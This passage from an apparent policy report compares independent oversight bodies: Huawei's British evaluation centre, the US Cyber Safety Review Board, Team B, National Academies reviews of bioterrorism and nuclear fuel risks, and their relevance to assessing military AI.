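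Publicity is also harder to use when the warning is secret. If a cleared board found that an AI model ignored contradictory evidence in a missile warning centre, it might be unable to publish either the warning or the Pentagon's reply. Members of Congress with access to both could still act, especially if the law sent them every overdue answer automatically, but even that might not be enough. The nuclear board sent Congress its report on denied access on 10 July 2026, and Neugeboren (2026) was still reporting the restrictions in late November in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*.

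## Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain and the US Cyber Safety Review Board

Officials are withholding information from the nuclear safety board even though it has a legal right to see it. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, had no legal duty to open its products to British testers, but it let them read its source code and paid their salaries. The testers held the same clearance as intelligence officers, and their findings about Huawei were often damning.

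The US Cyber Safety Review Board combined company and government knowledge by having technology executives and officials investigate serious hacks together from 2022 to 2025, including one that exposed major failings at Microsoft.

### A test centre inside the company

In 2003 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, told officials that Huawei wanted to supply equipment for a £10 billion upgrade of the network. Officials did not tell ministers until 2006, a year after BT signed the contract. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), officials knew the government had powers to intervene but thought using them would do too much damage to trade and diplomacy.

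Other phone companies then bought from Huawei too. In 2010 the government persuaded the company to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. By January 2013 the centre had 22 staff, all British. Its director had come from GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

The centre tested equipment by itself, in product evaluations, and as part of a particular phone company's network, in solution evaluations. Solution evaluations came close to a joint assessment, because a flaw that is dangerous in one network may do little harm in another that keeps outsiders away from the faulty equipment. GCHQ decided which products mattered to national security, so it could act on secret intelligence about threats without explaining it to Huawei.

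### The charge of self-policing

The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies for Parliament, had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. When the committee learned that Huawei ran it, it objected that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to be seen to provide it. The committee wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff.

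GCHQ replied that Huawei's employees could see the company's internal database of defects, which it almost never opened to outsiders, and could press its engineers in China to fix faults. Independent contractors, GCHQ said, had too little influence. The committee was unconvinced, pointing out that better engineering would not protect Britain from a deliberately planted flaw, and that Huawei's commercial reasons for hiding the database from other companies did not apply to GCHQ.

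The centre's early record supported the committee's view. Huawei did not begin to release all the code the testers needed until March 2012, more than a year after the centre opened. Only three of the five phone companies that used Huawei's equipment were using the centre.

Kim Darroch, the prime minister's national security adviser, reviewed the arrangement after the committee published its report in June 2013. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he recommended that the centre's staff remain Huawei employees, because Huawei's products contained code from hundreds of suppliers and its confidentiality agreements with them would have made it harder to show that code to outsiders. But he wanted GCHQ to lead the selection of the centre's senior staff, and he proposed an oversight board and a yearly audit.

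### The oversight board and the audit

GCHQ's head of cyber security, Ciaran Martin, chaired the new board, and a senior Huawei executive was his deputy. The other members included the head of Huawei's British business, the centre's director, officials from several departments, and executives from BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if members disagreed. Each year the board sent the national security adviser a report, which it also published.

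The government paid security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, hiring, test plans or findings. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) summarises the first audit, which found no major concerns. But the auditors did find that Huawei's British management had been setting the testers' bonuses, and that the centre's managers learned the amounts only afterwards. The Oversight Board rated this a low risk and told the managers to review future bonuses. That was rather lenient, since an employer can easily use bonuses to reward testers for softening their criticism.

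The board also limited the auditors to checking whether people were following the rules. The auditors did not assess the quality of the testing, which GCHQ reviewed separately, or whether the arrangement as a whole was a sensible way to test Huawei's products.

### What the testers found

| Year of testing | Product evaluations | The board's overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
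| 2017 | 27 | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Only limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Only limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Progress on specific faults; no overall improvement in quality |

The first serious problem was that the testers could not be sure the source code they had inspected matched the software running on British networks. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the version that a machine runs. When the testers compiled Huawei's source code themselves, they could not reproduce Huawei's binaries.

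The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* explained that the centre had also been working from incomplete code, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only a subset. Huawei sent everything again by the end of 2017, and every new package contained more code than the old one. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything.

An AI assessor could avoid part of this problem. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored in files, so the assessor could compare the digital fingerprints of two copies to check that they are identical. The assessor would still have to check that the filters and instructions around the model were the same.

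The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) described how testers compared the use of OpenSSL, a free library of code that encrypts internet traffic, in two versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, from four releases, and 304 partial copies, from 14 releases. Whenever someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and repair every affected copy.

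The newer version had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

Huawei's own rules told programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory. On one circuit board that handled outside traffic, between 9% and 22% of calls to three families of these functions used unsafe versions. Some code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one. The oversight board thought developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

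The testers reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies that year. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had taken over its work with Huawei, did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. This is only partly reassuring, because a planted flaw can look like a mistake, and code this disordered has many places to hide one. GCHQ had told Parliament years earlier that nobody could read so much code and be sure of finding everything.

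"Limited assurance" meant that the board doubted whether anyone could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment over the long term, given how the company wrote and maintained its software. The board was not saying that British networks had become less safe. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board noted that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement.

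By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported, and the testers could match eight products to their source code. But they kept finding new problems of the same kinds. The centre could get individual faults repaired, but it could not make a company with well over 100,000 employees write better software.

### Why Huawei's money did not buy silence

Huawei paid the testers, but the British government had much control over their careers. Testers had to keep their security clearance to keep their jobs. GCHQ led the selection of the centre's director, and GCHQ's technical staff approved the yearly test plan. In contrast, OpenAI's published account of its cleared staff at the Pentagon mentions no official with such powers.

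Huawei also could not edit the findings before the government saw them. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), since 2012 the centre had sent each finding to the government, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. But when it found a flaw serious enough to matter nationally in 2019, it delayed giving Huawei the full details so that British networks had time to protect themselves.

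The NCSC also made its own checks. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, its experts picked OpenSSL as a test case and had Huawei's engineers search the company's live development database for it. The search showed that Huawei let its products use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws.

Huawei put up with this because it wanted to persuade other governments that its equipment was safe, and a British test centre was its best advertisement. Leaving would have looked like an admission of guilt. Most AI companies that sell to governments also want a reputation for safety, though they may have less need to prove that they aren't working for a foreign power.

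It probably also helped that the centre's findings concerned poor engineering. Every manufacturer's software has flaws, so Huawei could admit to them and promise to do better. The centre never had to accuse its owner of spying, which would have been a much harder test of its independence.

Even so, Huawei could delay matters. In 2016 the centre reported many of the problems with how Huawei managed its code, and Huawei rejected the findings. The HCSEC Oversight Board still concluded in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later it acknowledged that the problems from the 2016 report remained and affected the company's whole range of products. The testers had been right, but the board above them, on which Huawei sat, was slow to act on their findings.

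### Why ministers removed Huawei

In January 2020 ministers decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks, although they had already seen two reports offering only limited assurance. They reversed the decision in July. Meyer (2020) reported in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment* that phone companies had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by 2027.

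The main change between January and July came in May, when the US Commerce Department restricted the use of American technology to make chips for Huawei anywhere in the world. Huawei would have to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts, and much of what the testers had learned about the old products would no longer apply. The NCSC, which had called the centre a fundamental component of Britain's arrangements for Huawei, now concluded that the sanction "prevents the functioning" of the British strategy (quoted in 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report*). The NCSC issued new advice on 14 July (NCSC, 2020), and the minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, gave the uncertainty about Huawei's supplies as the reason for the ban (Dowden, 2020, in *2020 Statement on Huawei*).

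*The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argued that the advice was about whether Huawei could still function as a supplier when the American government seemed determined to stop it, and did not reflect any new judgment of China's intentions. Politics also mattered, and Meyer described the ban as giving in to pressure from the United States and from many Conservative members of Parliament. Ministers accepted the ban's high cost, which Civil Service World reported in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*.

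The centre's findings still had some influence. Replacing parts is riskier for a company that manages its software badly, and the oversight board had warned that new products would be harder to assess. But ministers knew about the bad software in January and let Huawei stay. The board had no input into the decisions of 2020 and no power over what phone companies bought. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Britain's earlier confidence in managing the risk had helped other European governments justify avoiding a full ban. The centre may therefore have helped Huawei abroad despite its criticism of the company.

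The American sanctions also made it hard for the centre to buy the tools it needed, because it was part of Huawei's British company, which the United States had put on a trade blacklist. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company, which CorpSignals' business directory entry *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* still lists as active.

The next audit found that the letter giving the centre's director authority over budgets and hiring had expired on 20 December, and that Huawei had been late to renew it. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) added that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products to test, and attributed this to uncertainty about a new telecoms law. Whatever the cause, the centre's access depended on Huawei, which had less reason to cooperate once Britain decided to remove it from 5G.

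### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Biden administration modelled the Cyber Safety Review Board on the agency that investigates American air crashes. A 2021 executive order called for the board, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with 15 members. Some came from bodies such as the NSA, the FBI and the Pentagon, and others from technology and security companies. Robert Silvers, a senior Homeland Security official, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy.

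The officials on the Cyber Safety Review Board knew about the attackers from secret investigations, and the company experts knew how large computer systems fail. The board worked out what had gone wrong after an attack and published recommendations, whereas Huawei's testers examined products before anyone relied on them.

The company members all had other jobs, often at firms that competed with the one under review or might be reviewed next, so the board recused anyone with a conflict of interest. Adkins took no part in the review of Microsoft, one of Google's main rivals. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike who by then ran a think tank, acted as deputy chair.

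Recusal keeps a rival from shaping the verdict, but it can also remove the person who best understands the technology. The board made up for this by interviewing Microsoft's competitors, including Google, as witnesses about how they protected their own systems. A member whose company might be reviewed next year also has a reason to prefer a lenient board, and recusal does less to solve that problem. Critics therefore wanted full-time members with no other employer to protect.

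The board also had no subpoena power, so it could not force a company to answer questions or hand over documents. The Biden administration asked Congress for that power, but Congress did not grant it. Air crash investigators have subpoena power, along with a permanent staff and legal independence from the transport department.

The board's choice of subjects shows another weakness. The executive order had told it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies got into several federal agencies through a software update. The board instead began with a flaw in Log4j, free software that volunteers maintained. That subject was worthwhile, but it was unlikely to embarrass a large company or a government department.

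### The Microsoft report

In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and they used it to forge digital passes to other people's accounts. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to get into government ones.

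The board published its report in April 2024. It concluded that the attack "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It blamed a series of avoidable errors, and found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023. It later told the board it had no evidence for this, but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

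This episode is the best evidence that the board could establish the facts without a subpoena. Its members knew enough to doubt Microsoft's account, and they kept asking questions. They also learned from the victim, the State Department, which had discovered the break-in because it paid extra for detailed activity records and had set up its own alert to monitor them. Customers on cheaper plans did not have those records. Neither Microsoft nor the government could have explained the whole failure alone.

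Microsoft cooperated, and in June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. But Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government, and refusing to cooperate would have seriously hurt its business. A company that depended less on federal contracts, or had more to hide, might have refused.

The report also eases the worry about capture by industry, at least for that review. Technology executives sat on the board, yet it severely criticised Microsoft, one of the largest technology companies. There is less evidence about how it would have treated the government. The director of CISA, Homeland Security's cyber agency, appointed the board's members, and CISA funded and supported it. Blaming CISA for missing an attack would have tested the board's independence more than blaming Microsoft did.

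Congress had never written the Cyber Safety Review Board into law, so officials could remove its members with a memorandum. In late 2024 the board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had broken into several American phone companies and intercepted some officials' communications. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, saying he wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The order removed the review board's members before they had finished their inquiry.

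## Outside reviews of secret threat and risk estimates

The Cyber Safety Review Board studied hacks that had already happened. Outsiders have a harder time checking a secret estimate of an attack that may never come, because there is no damage to examine. In 1976 a group known as Team B redid the American intelligence agencies' assessment of the Soviet Union's nuclear aims. Committees of the National Academies studied possible terrorist attacks on stored nuclear fuel in 2004 and reviewed the government's method for ranking bioterrorist threats from 2006 to 2008.

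### Three panels

Every year the CIA and other US intelligence agencies wrote a joint National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advised the president on the quality of intelligence, thought these estimates were too low. Its members included Edward Teller, who had led the first reactor safety committee, and John Foster, who later helped write the report that criticised Trident.

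In August 1975 the board's chairman asked President Ford to let outsiders compete with the agencies. The CIA's director, William Colby, persuaded the board to examine an existing estimate first. The board found weaknesses in the estimate and asked again in April 1976, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

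There were three panels, on Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet objectives. The name "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. That panel's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the members were "deliberately selected" from experts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

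Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, recalled that the CIA gave him a list, mostly of officers and defence scientists. He took two people from it and proposed the others himself. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency. When Pipes asked whether he was to be a judge or an advocate, officials told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate. The president's board also had a say in the experiment's purpose. Pipes handed out a letter from one of its members explaining that purpose, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

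The CIA gave the team the data its own analysts were using and whatever else the team requested, though members had to read the most sensitive papers at the agency's headquarters. The team had 12 weeks, which it admitted was not enough.

On 5 November the two sides met to criticise each other's drafts. The CIA sent junior analysts, some of them barely out of graduate school, to argue with generals and professors. Pipes remembered one of them sitting open-mouthed, unable to answer a question. Because the sides were unevenly matched, the meeting was a poor test of whose evidence was better. The Senate committee blamed the CIA for the mismatch.

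### What Team B got wrong

Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. American officials generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a way to deter it. Team B used Soviet military writings and weapons programmes to argue that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It concluded that they were seeking superiority, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

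Team B also made forecasts that historians could later check. It expected the Soviet Union to have built "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984. The real figure was 235, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective by Raymond Garthoff. He lists other errors, including a mobile missile defence system that the Soviet Union never fielded. Team B also saw no sign that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet strategic forces, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. Garthoff was hardly neutral, since he had helped to negotiate the arms control treaties that Team B's members distrusted, but the bomber count does not depend on his views.

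The Backfire also shows how easily a critic can repeat the mistake he is criticising, because Team B in effect inferred Soviet plans from American ones. The agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union meant the bomber to attack Europe and Asia or the United States. Team B pointed out that the US Air Force planned to refuel its FB-111 bombers in flight so that they could reach Soviet targets, and that the Backfire could refuel too. It acknowledged that the Soviet Union had few tankers and had practised refuelling very little. The Soviet Union eventually deployed the Backfire for Europe and Asia.

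Garthoff also criticises how Team B treated missing evidence. The agencies had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without listening for them, and Team B considered this ominous. If evidence of a weapon and a lack of evidence both count as signs of danger, nothing an intelligence agency finds can show that the danger is small.

### The missile accuracy panel

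The Senate committee thought the two technical panels had been the most useful, with give and take between them and the agencies. The panel on missile accuracy looks less successful now, because the agencies had already overrated the accuracy of the new Soviet missiles and overrated it further after the panel's review. Analysts measure accuracy by the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that the agencies put this distance at about 470 metres before the review and generally at about 400 metres afterwards. The figure in Soviet records is 650 to 700 metres.

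Small changes in accuracy matter a great deal when the target is a missile in a hardened silo. If an explosion within R metres destroys the silo, and half of the warheads land within D metres of it, the chance that one warhead succeeds is roughly

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/D)²)

Suppose that R is 400 metres. One warhead then has a 50% chance of destroying a silo if D is 400 metres, 39% if D is 470 metres and 20% if D is 700 metres. Firing two warheads at each silo would destroy about 75% of the silos if D is 400 metres and 36% if D is 700 metres.

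Such calculations were the basis for the "window of vulnerability", the fear that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Podvig estimates that Soviet missiles barely reached this capability in 1991, a decade after American intelligence had credited them with it. The panel was not solely to blame for the overestimates of the late 1970s, which Garthoff attributes to Soviet flight tests that had seemed to go better than expected. But the review shows that experts with the right clearances can have a constructive discussion and still move an estimate in the wrong direction.

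### The case for Team B

The agencies had given the president's board good reason to worry. In 1964 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have between 400 and 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Their forecasts stayed too low for several more years. Garthoff accepts that mirror-imaging caused some of the CIA's mistakes. For example, CIA analysts did not understand why the Soviet Union built so many medium-range missiles, because the analysts themselves cared most about weapons that could reach America.

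Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the way the team was chosen, arguing that it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with the official estimates if the aim was to find out why those estimates had been wrong. He compared it with a hypothetical review in 1962 by people who had doubted the "missile gap", an earlier false alarm about Soviet superiority. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the Senate committee had judged the procedure without judging which side was right. His complaint was reasonable, although nobody outside Moscow could have settled the matter in 1978. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the team with exposing habits that distort American assessments of adversaries.

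Moynihan's argument holds if the reader knows he is getting one side of a case and has someone who can argue the other. The Senate committee concluded that the choice of panel members had "predetermined" the outcome. It supported outside reviews in principle but wanted broadly representative panels.

People who were there disagree about how much Team B changed. Pipes wrote that the agencies' revised estimate matched his team's view on all the essentials. Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect, though it made some of the CIA's statements on Soviet aims more cautious. A draft CIA memorandum, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), considered whether to discard the report or treat it as a "useful but unsteady step". Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, places the exercise at the turning point between a decade when the CIA underestimated Soviet forces and one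 when it overestimated them.

The Boston Globe described the exercise in October 1976, before the team had finished, and the New York Times put it on the front page in December. But the report stayed classified, so politicians and columnists argued about conclusions they had not read. Ten years later Pipes was still complaining that the CIA was protecting itself from embarrassment rather than its sources from exposure. The Senate committee handled its own inquiry better by writing a classified report and publishing a summary.

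### The bioterrorism event tree

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished the first in 2006. It ranked 28 pathogens and toxins by the risk that terrorists would use them.

DHS used an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into steps. For instance, terrorists might choose anthrax or plague, then an airport or a food factory, and the police might or might not stop them. Each possibility is a branch with its own probability. Experts often had to estimate these probabilities because there had been so few attacks. Analysts multiply the probabilities along a path to find the chance of that sequence, then calculate the expected harm over all the paths, as in the earlier example of a model's routine and crisis failures.

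Engineers use event trees to study reactors, where the method makes good sense because a pump's failure isn't deliberately timed to happen while the backup pump is under repair. The committee that reviewed the DHS assessment had one main conceptual objection to using event trees for terrorism, which was that a terrorist might well wait to attack until a safeguard is down.

DHS had requested and paid for the review, but it could not choose the committee's members. The National Research Council, which then ran the Academies' studies, chose them for their competence and with regard for "appropriate balance", according to its *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements*. The Federal Advisory Committee Act forbids an agency to use advice from an Academies committee that the agency controls.

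The final report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), identified mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. The committee also found models far more detailed than the data could support. It criticised DHS for presenting each pathogen's share of the total risk instead of the amount of risk it posed. If a new vaccine programme halved every risk, the shares would stay the same and officials would see no improvement. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults, and not to extend the method to chemical and radiological attacks.

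### An attacker who switches targets

An invented example shows why the attacker's choices matter. A terrorist group can attack an airport, causing 100 units of harm, or a stadium, causing 80. Experts think there is a 70% chance it will choose the airport. The government can afford one of two measures. Filters at the airport would cut the harm there to 10. A stockpile of medicine would cut the harm by 40% at either site.

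| Measure | Expected harm if the 70% and 30% stay fixed | Harm if the group picks the most damaging target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 100 |
| Filters at the airport | 31 | 80 |
| Stockpile of medicine | 56 | 60 |

With fixed probabilities, the filters look much better than the stockpile. But a group that notices the filters will attack the stadium and cause 80 units of harm, so the stockpile is the better choice against that group. A government relying on the event tree would therefore choose the wrong measure, even if the experts were right about what the group would have done had the government not acted.

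The committee collected alternative methods that treat the attacker as someone making decisions. These also have a weakness, because real terrorists may not know where the defences are, may lack the skill to change plans, or may want a particular target for symbolic reasons. In the example, the filters are still the better choice if the group has less than about a 56% chance of noticing them and switching. Analysts can also keep the event tree, as long as they ask the experts for new probabilities each time they consider a new defence instead of treating the old ones as fixed.

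The same error could occur in a risk assessment of military AI. A developer might find that its model rarely ignores contradictory evidence in ordinary use. But an adversary who discovered which kinds of report cause this fault would send more of them, probably when the mistake would do the most damage. The failure rate would then depend partly on what the adversary knew, which intelligence officers should assess rather than the developer.

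### The department's response

DHS said publicly it greatly valued the review and would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in its later assessments, which left DHS to decide which recommendations qualified. The assessments were due every two years.

DHS was less polite in its technical response, complaining that some of the advice was "far afield" from a review of methodology. The president had prescribed the scope of the assessments and the way to present them, so the department's scientists could not readily change either. They also observed that many of the key recommendations had hardly changed since the interim report. They seem to have meant this as a criticism of the committee, but the committee had good reason to repeat advice that the department had not yet acted on.

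DHS attached several hundred pages of supporting material, including a rebuttal of the alleged mathematical errors, a summary of a poll of risk analysts, and a survey of research on applying probability to an "intelligent adversary". The specialists disagreed about how to apply probability to such an adversary, and DHS was entitled to defend its method, but there is less room for disagreement about arithmetic. The committee found the alleged mistakes because it could examine how DHS did its calculations, and other experts could then check the committee's work.

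### Attacks on stored nuclear fuel

Access was harder to get for the study of nuclear fuel. Nuclear plants keep used fuel in deep pools of water, which cools it and shields the workers. In 2003 a group of independent scientists and policy analysts warned that if terrorists drained a crowded pool, the metal tubes around the fuel could catch fire, contaminating a large area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, considered the danger much smaller. Congress asked the Academies for an independent study, and the commission and DHS paid for it.

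The committee delivered a classified report in July 2004. It concluded that a successful attack would be difficult but possible, and that under some conditions draining a pool could start a fire that spread through the fuel. It suggested fairly cheap precautions, such as surrounding the hottest fuel with older, cooler fuel and installing sprays to keep the fuel cool if the water drained away. Moving fuel into dry casks would be safer still in some respects, but the fuel has to cool in a pool for several years first.

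The committee reported that it could not examine some important questions, partly for lack of time and partly because it could not get the information from the commission. It therefore could not vouch for the guards and surveillance at the plants, and it recommended that someone independent of the commission and the industry review them. The commission had an interest in what the committee saw, because it was a sponsor of the study and its own judgment was in dispute. It also had a legitimate reason for caution, since a list of weak points at working reactors would help an attacker.

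The committee also found that security restrictions discouraged the commission from sharing its studies of possible attacks with plant operators and the makers of storage casks. These companies would have had to make the repairs.

### Publishing a secret report

The committee wrote a second version for the public, and the Academies and the commission argued for months over its contents. The commission worried that even facts that were harmless individually could help an attacker when compiled.

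In March 2005, before the public version was published, the commission sent Congress an unclassified letter disputing some of the committee's conclusions. An official at the Academies replied that people who read only the letter would not get a full picture of what the committee had said. The public version came out the following month with all the findings and recommendations from the classified report, some slightly reworded, but without details that might help terrorists.

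A public version like this can work well when the advice reveals less than the evidence behind it. Readers can learn that hot fuel should sit beside cool fuel without learning how to drain the pool. It works less well if the agency under review can describe the secret report in public before its authors can. Congress could have prevented this by setting a date for the public version when it ordered the study, or by requiring the agency to hold its rebuttal until the public version came out.

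The commission and the industry adopted some of the precautions. In 2016 another Academies committee was still calling for the independent review of security. Terrorists have never drained a fuel pool, so it remains unclear whether the commission or its critics judged the likelihood better. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima showed that a pool could come close to uncovering its fuel without an attack. At one unit, water leaking in from a neighbouring part of the reactor building helped keep the fuel covered.

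### The reviewers and their sponsors

| Review | Independence | Capture | Information access | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B | Free of the CIA, but chosen for one view | Strong evidence that it served one side of a policy dispute | The agencies' own data, by permission | Identified a real bias; many forecasts wrong; influence disputed |
| Bioterrorism committee | Balanced members whom DHS paid for but did not choose | No clear sign | Enough to check the method | Found serious faults; DHS promised to adopt what it accepted |
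| Stored fuel committee | Balanced members; the agency in dispute helped to pay | No clear sign | Incomplete, because the commission withheld some information | Useful precautions, partly adopted; its view of the danger remains untested |

Team B's predictions were the least accurate of the three, although it had the best access. Its members fitted the extra facts into a view they already held, and the president's board had wanted people with that view. The board was also vulnerable to politics. President Carter abolished it in 1977, and President Reagan restored it in 1981. It is now the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, and the president can replace its members at will.

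The Academies' committees were better protected against one-sided membership, but neither could compel an agency to hand over a document or follow the committee's advice. They also disbanded when they finished, so no member was responsible for checking whether the next assessment was any better.

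## How the cases compare

Team B and the Academies' committees disbanded after a single study, so nobody could dismiss their members halfway through a term. Members of standing bodies can be dismissed that way, and several of these bodies lost their members in 2025. One was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which checks whether American counterterrorism programmes respect people's privacy. Its members, up to five people appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, can read secret files on the programmes.

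None of these bodies does well on all four tests.

| Body | Independence | Capture | Information access | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA tests under Executive Order 14409 | Free of the companies, but not of the White House | Suspected, because three companies edited the rules in private | The model, if the company agrees | Secret |
| Commerce Department's testing centre | Low; one head lasted four days | Not shown | Models, by agreement | Over 40 evaluations; public reports on models stopped in June 2026 |
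| NNSA tests of Claude | Free of Anthropic, but not of the president | No sign | Claude in a Top Secret cloud, by agreement | Led to a working classifier; findings secret |
| British AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | No sign | Unreleased models, by agreement | Published some results |
| OpenAI's cleared staff | None from their employer | Obvious risk; no evidence yet | Possibly both sides' secrets, by permission | Nothing public |
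| Nuclear weapon safety groups | Low; the service picks the chair | By the agency, whose requirements they had to accept | Designs, crews and accident records, under Pentagon rules | SRAM-A stayed on alert until 1990 |
| Drell panel | High; it reported to Congress | No sign | Weapons secrets, with Congress behind it | Found the Trident danger |
| Laboratories' yearly assessments | Rivals check each other, but the NNSA funds them all | Pressure not to ask for a nuclear test | Very good, within one government | Reports reach the president unchanged; no deadline for repairs |
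| JASON | Picks its members, but sponsors pick the questions | Doubts in 2019, eased in 2026 | Whatever the sponsor supplies | Helped to stop several bad projects; many reports secret |
| Defense Science Board | Low; the secretary appoints and dismisses | Industry ties; not shown | By the Pentagon's permission | Blunt about lost control of warheads in 2007 |
| Reactor safeguards committee | The AEC chose members, who had other jobs | No sign in 1956 | Too little data to judge the Fermi reactor | Right that fuel could melt; the AEC issued the permit anyway |
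| Nuclear facilities safety board | The energy secretary can't dismiss members; the president can leave seats empty | No sign | By legal right, but often denied in 2026 | Department usually accepted its advice, sometimes acted late |
| Huawei's test centre | Huawei paid; GCHQ controlled clearances | Oversight board too lenient in 2017 | Source code, by Huawei's consent | Hundreds of real faults; little change in engineering |
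| Cyber Safety Review Board | Members had other employers; officials could remove them all | No sign in the Microsoft review | Depended on cooperation | Exposed Microsoft's failings; removed during its next inquiry |
| Team B | Free of the CIA, but chosen for one view | By a faction | The agencies' own data, by permission | Found a real bias; many forecasts wrong |
| Academies' committees | Agencies paid but didn't choose members | No sign | Good on bioterrorism, incomplete on stored fuel | Sound criticism, partly adopted |
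| PCLOB | An independent agency since 2007, but the president dismissed members | Only one party's member remains | Surveillance secrets, by law | Congress adopted 10 of 26 proposals in 2024 |

### What protected independence

JASON's control over its own membership probably did the most to encourage candour, but it did not guarantee the group's survival. JASON had several sponsors when DARPA withdrew in 2002, but they could not help because their money went through DARPA. In 2019 the NNSA rescued the group by writing its own contract. Extra sponsors are useful if they can pay separately, though a group may then feel indebted to the sponsor that rescues it.

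Huawei's testers had a different kind of protection. The company paid their wages, but GCHQ could end their careers by withdrawing their clearances, so neither completely controlled them. This probably protected them better than a second sponsor with the same interests as the first would have. One weakness was that GCHQ had defended the arrangement to Parliament and would have been embarrassed if it failed.

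Legal standing has protected these bodies' reports better than it has protected their members. The AEC chose the reactor committee's members both before and after 1957, but after 1957 it could no longer keep the committee's reports on power reactors from the public. The laboratory directors' assessments must reach the president unaltered. Congress gave members of the nuclear facilities board and PCLOB fixed terms, but by late 2025 each board had one member.

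### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004 and at first let the president dismiss its members at will. The White House then heavily edited the board's first report to Congress. According to the Brennan Center's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), filed by eleven legislators who supported the dismissed members, Congress responded in 2007 by making the board an independent agency. Congress deleted the words that let members serve "at the pleasure of the President", but did not add a rule that the president could dismiss them only for cause.

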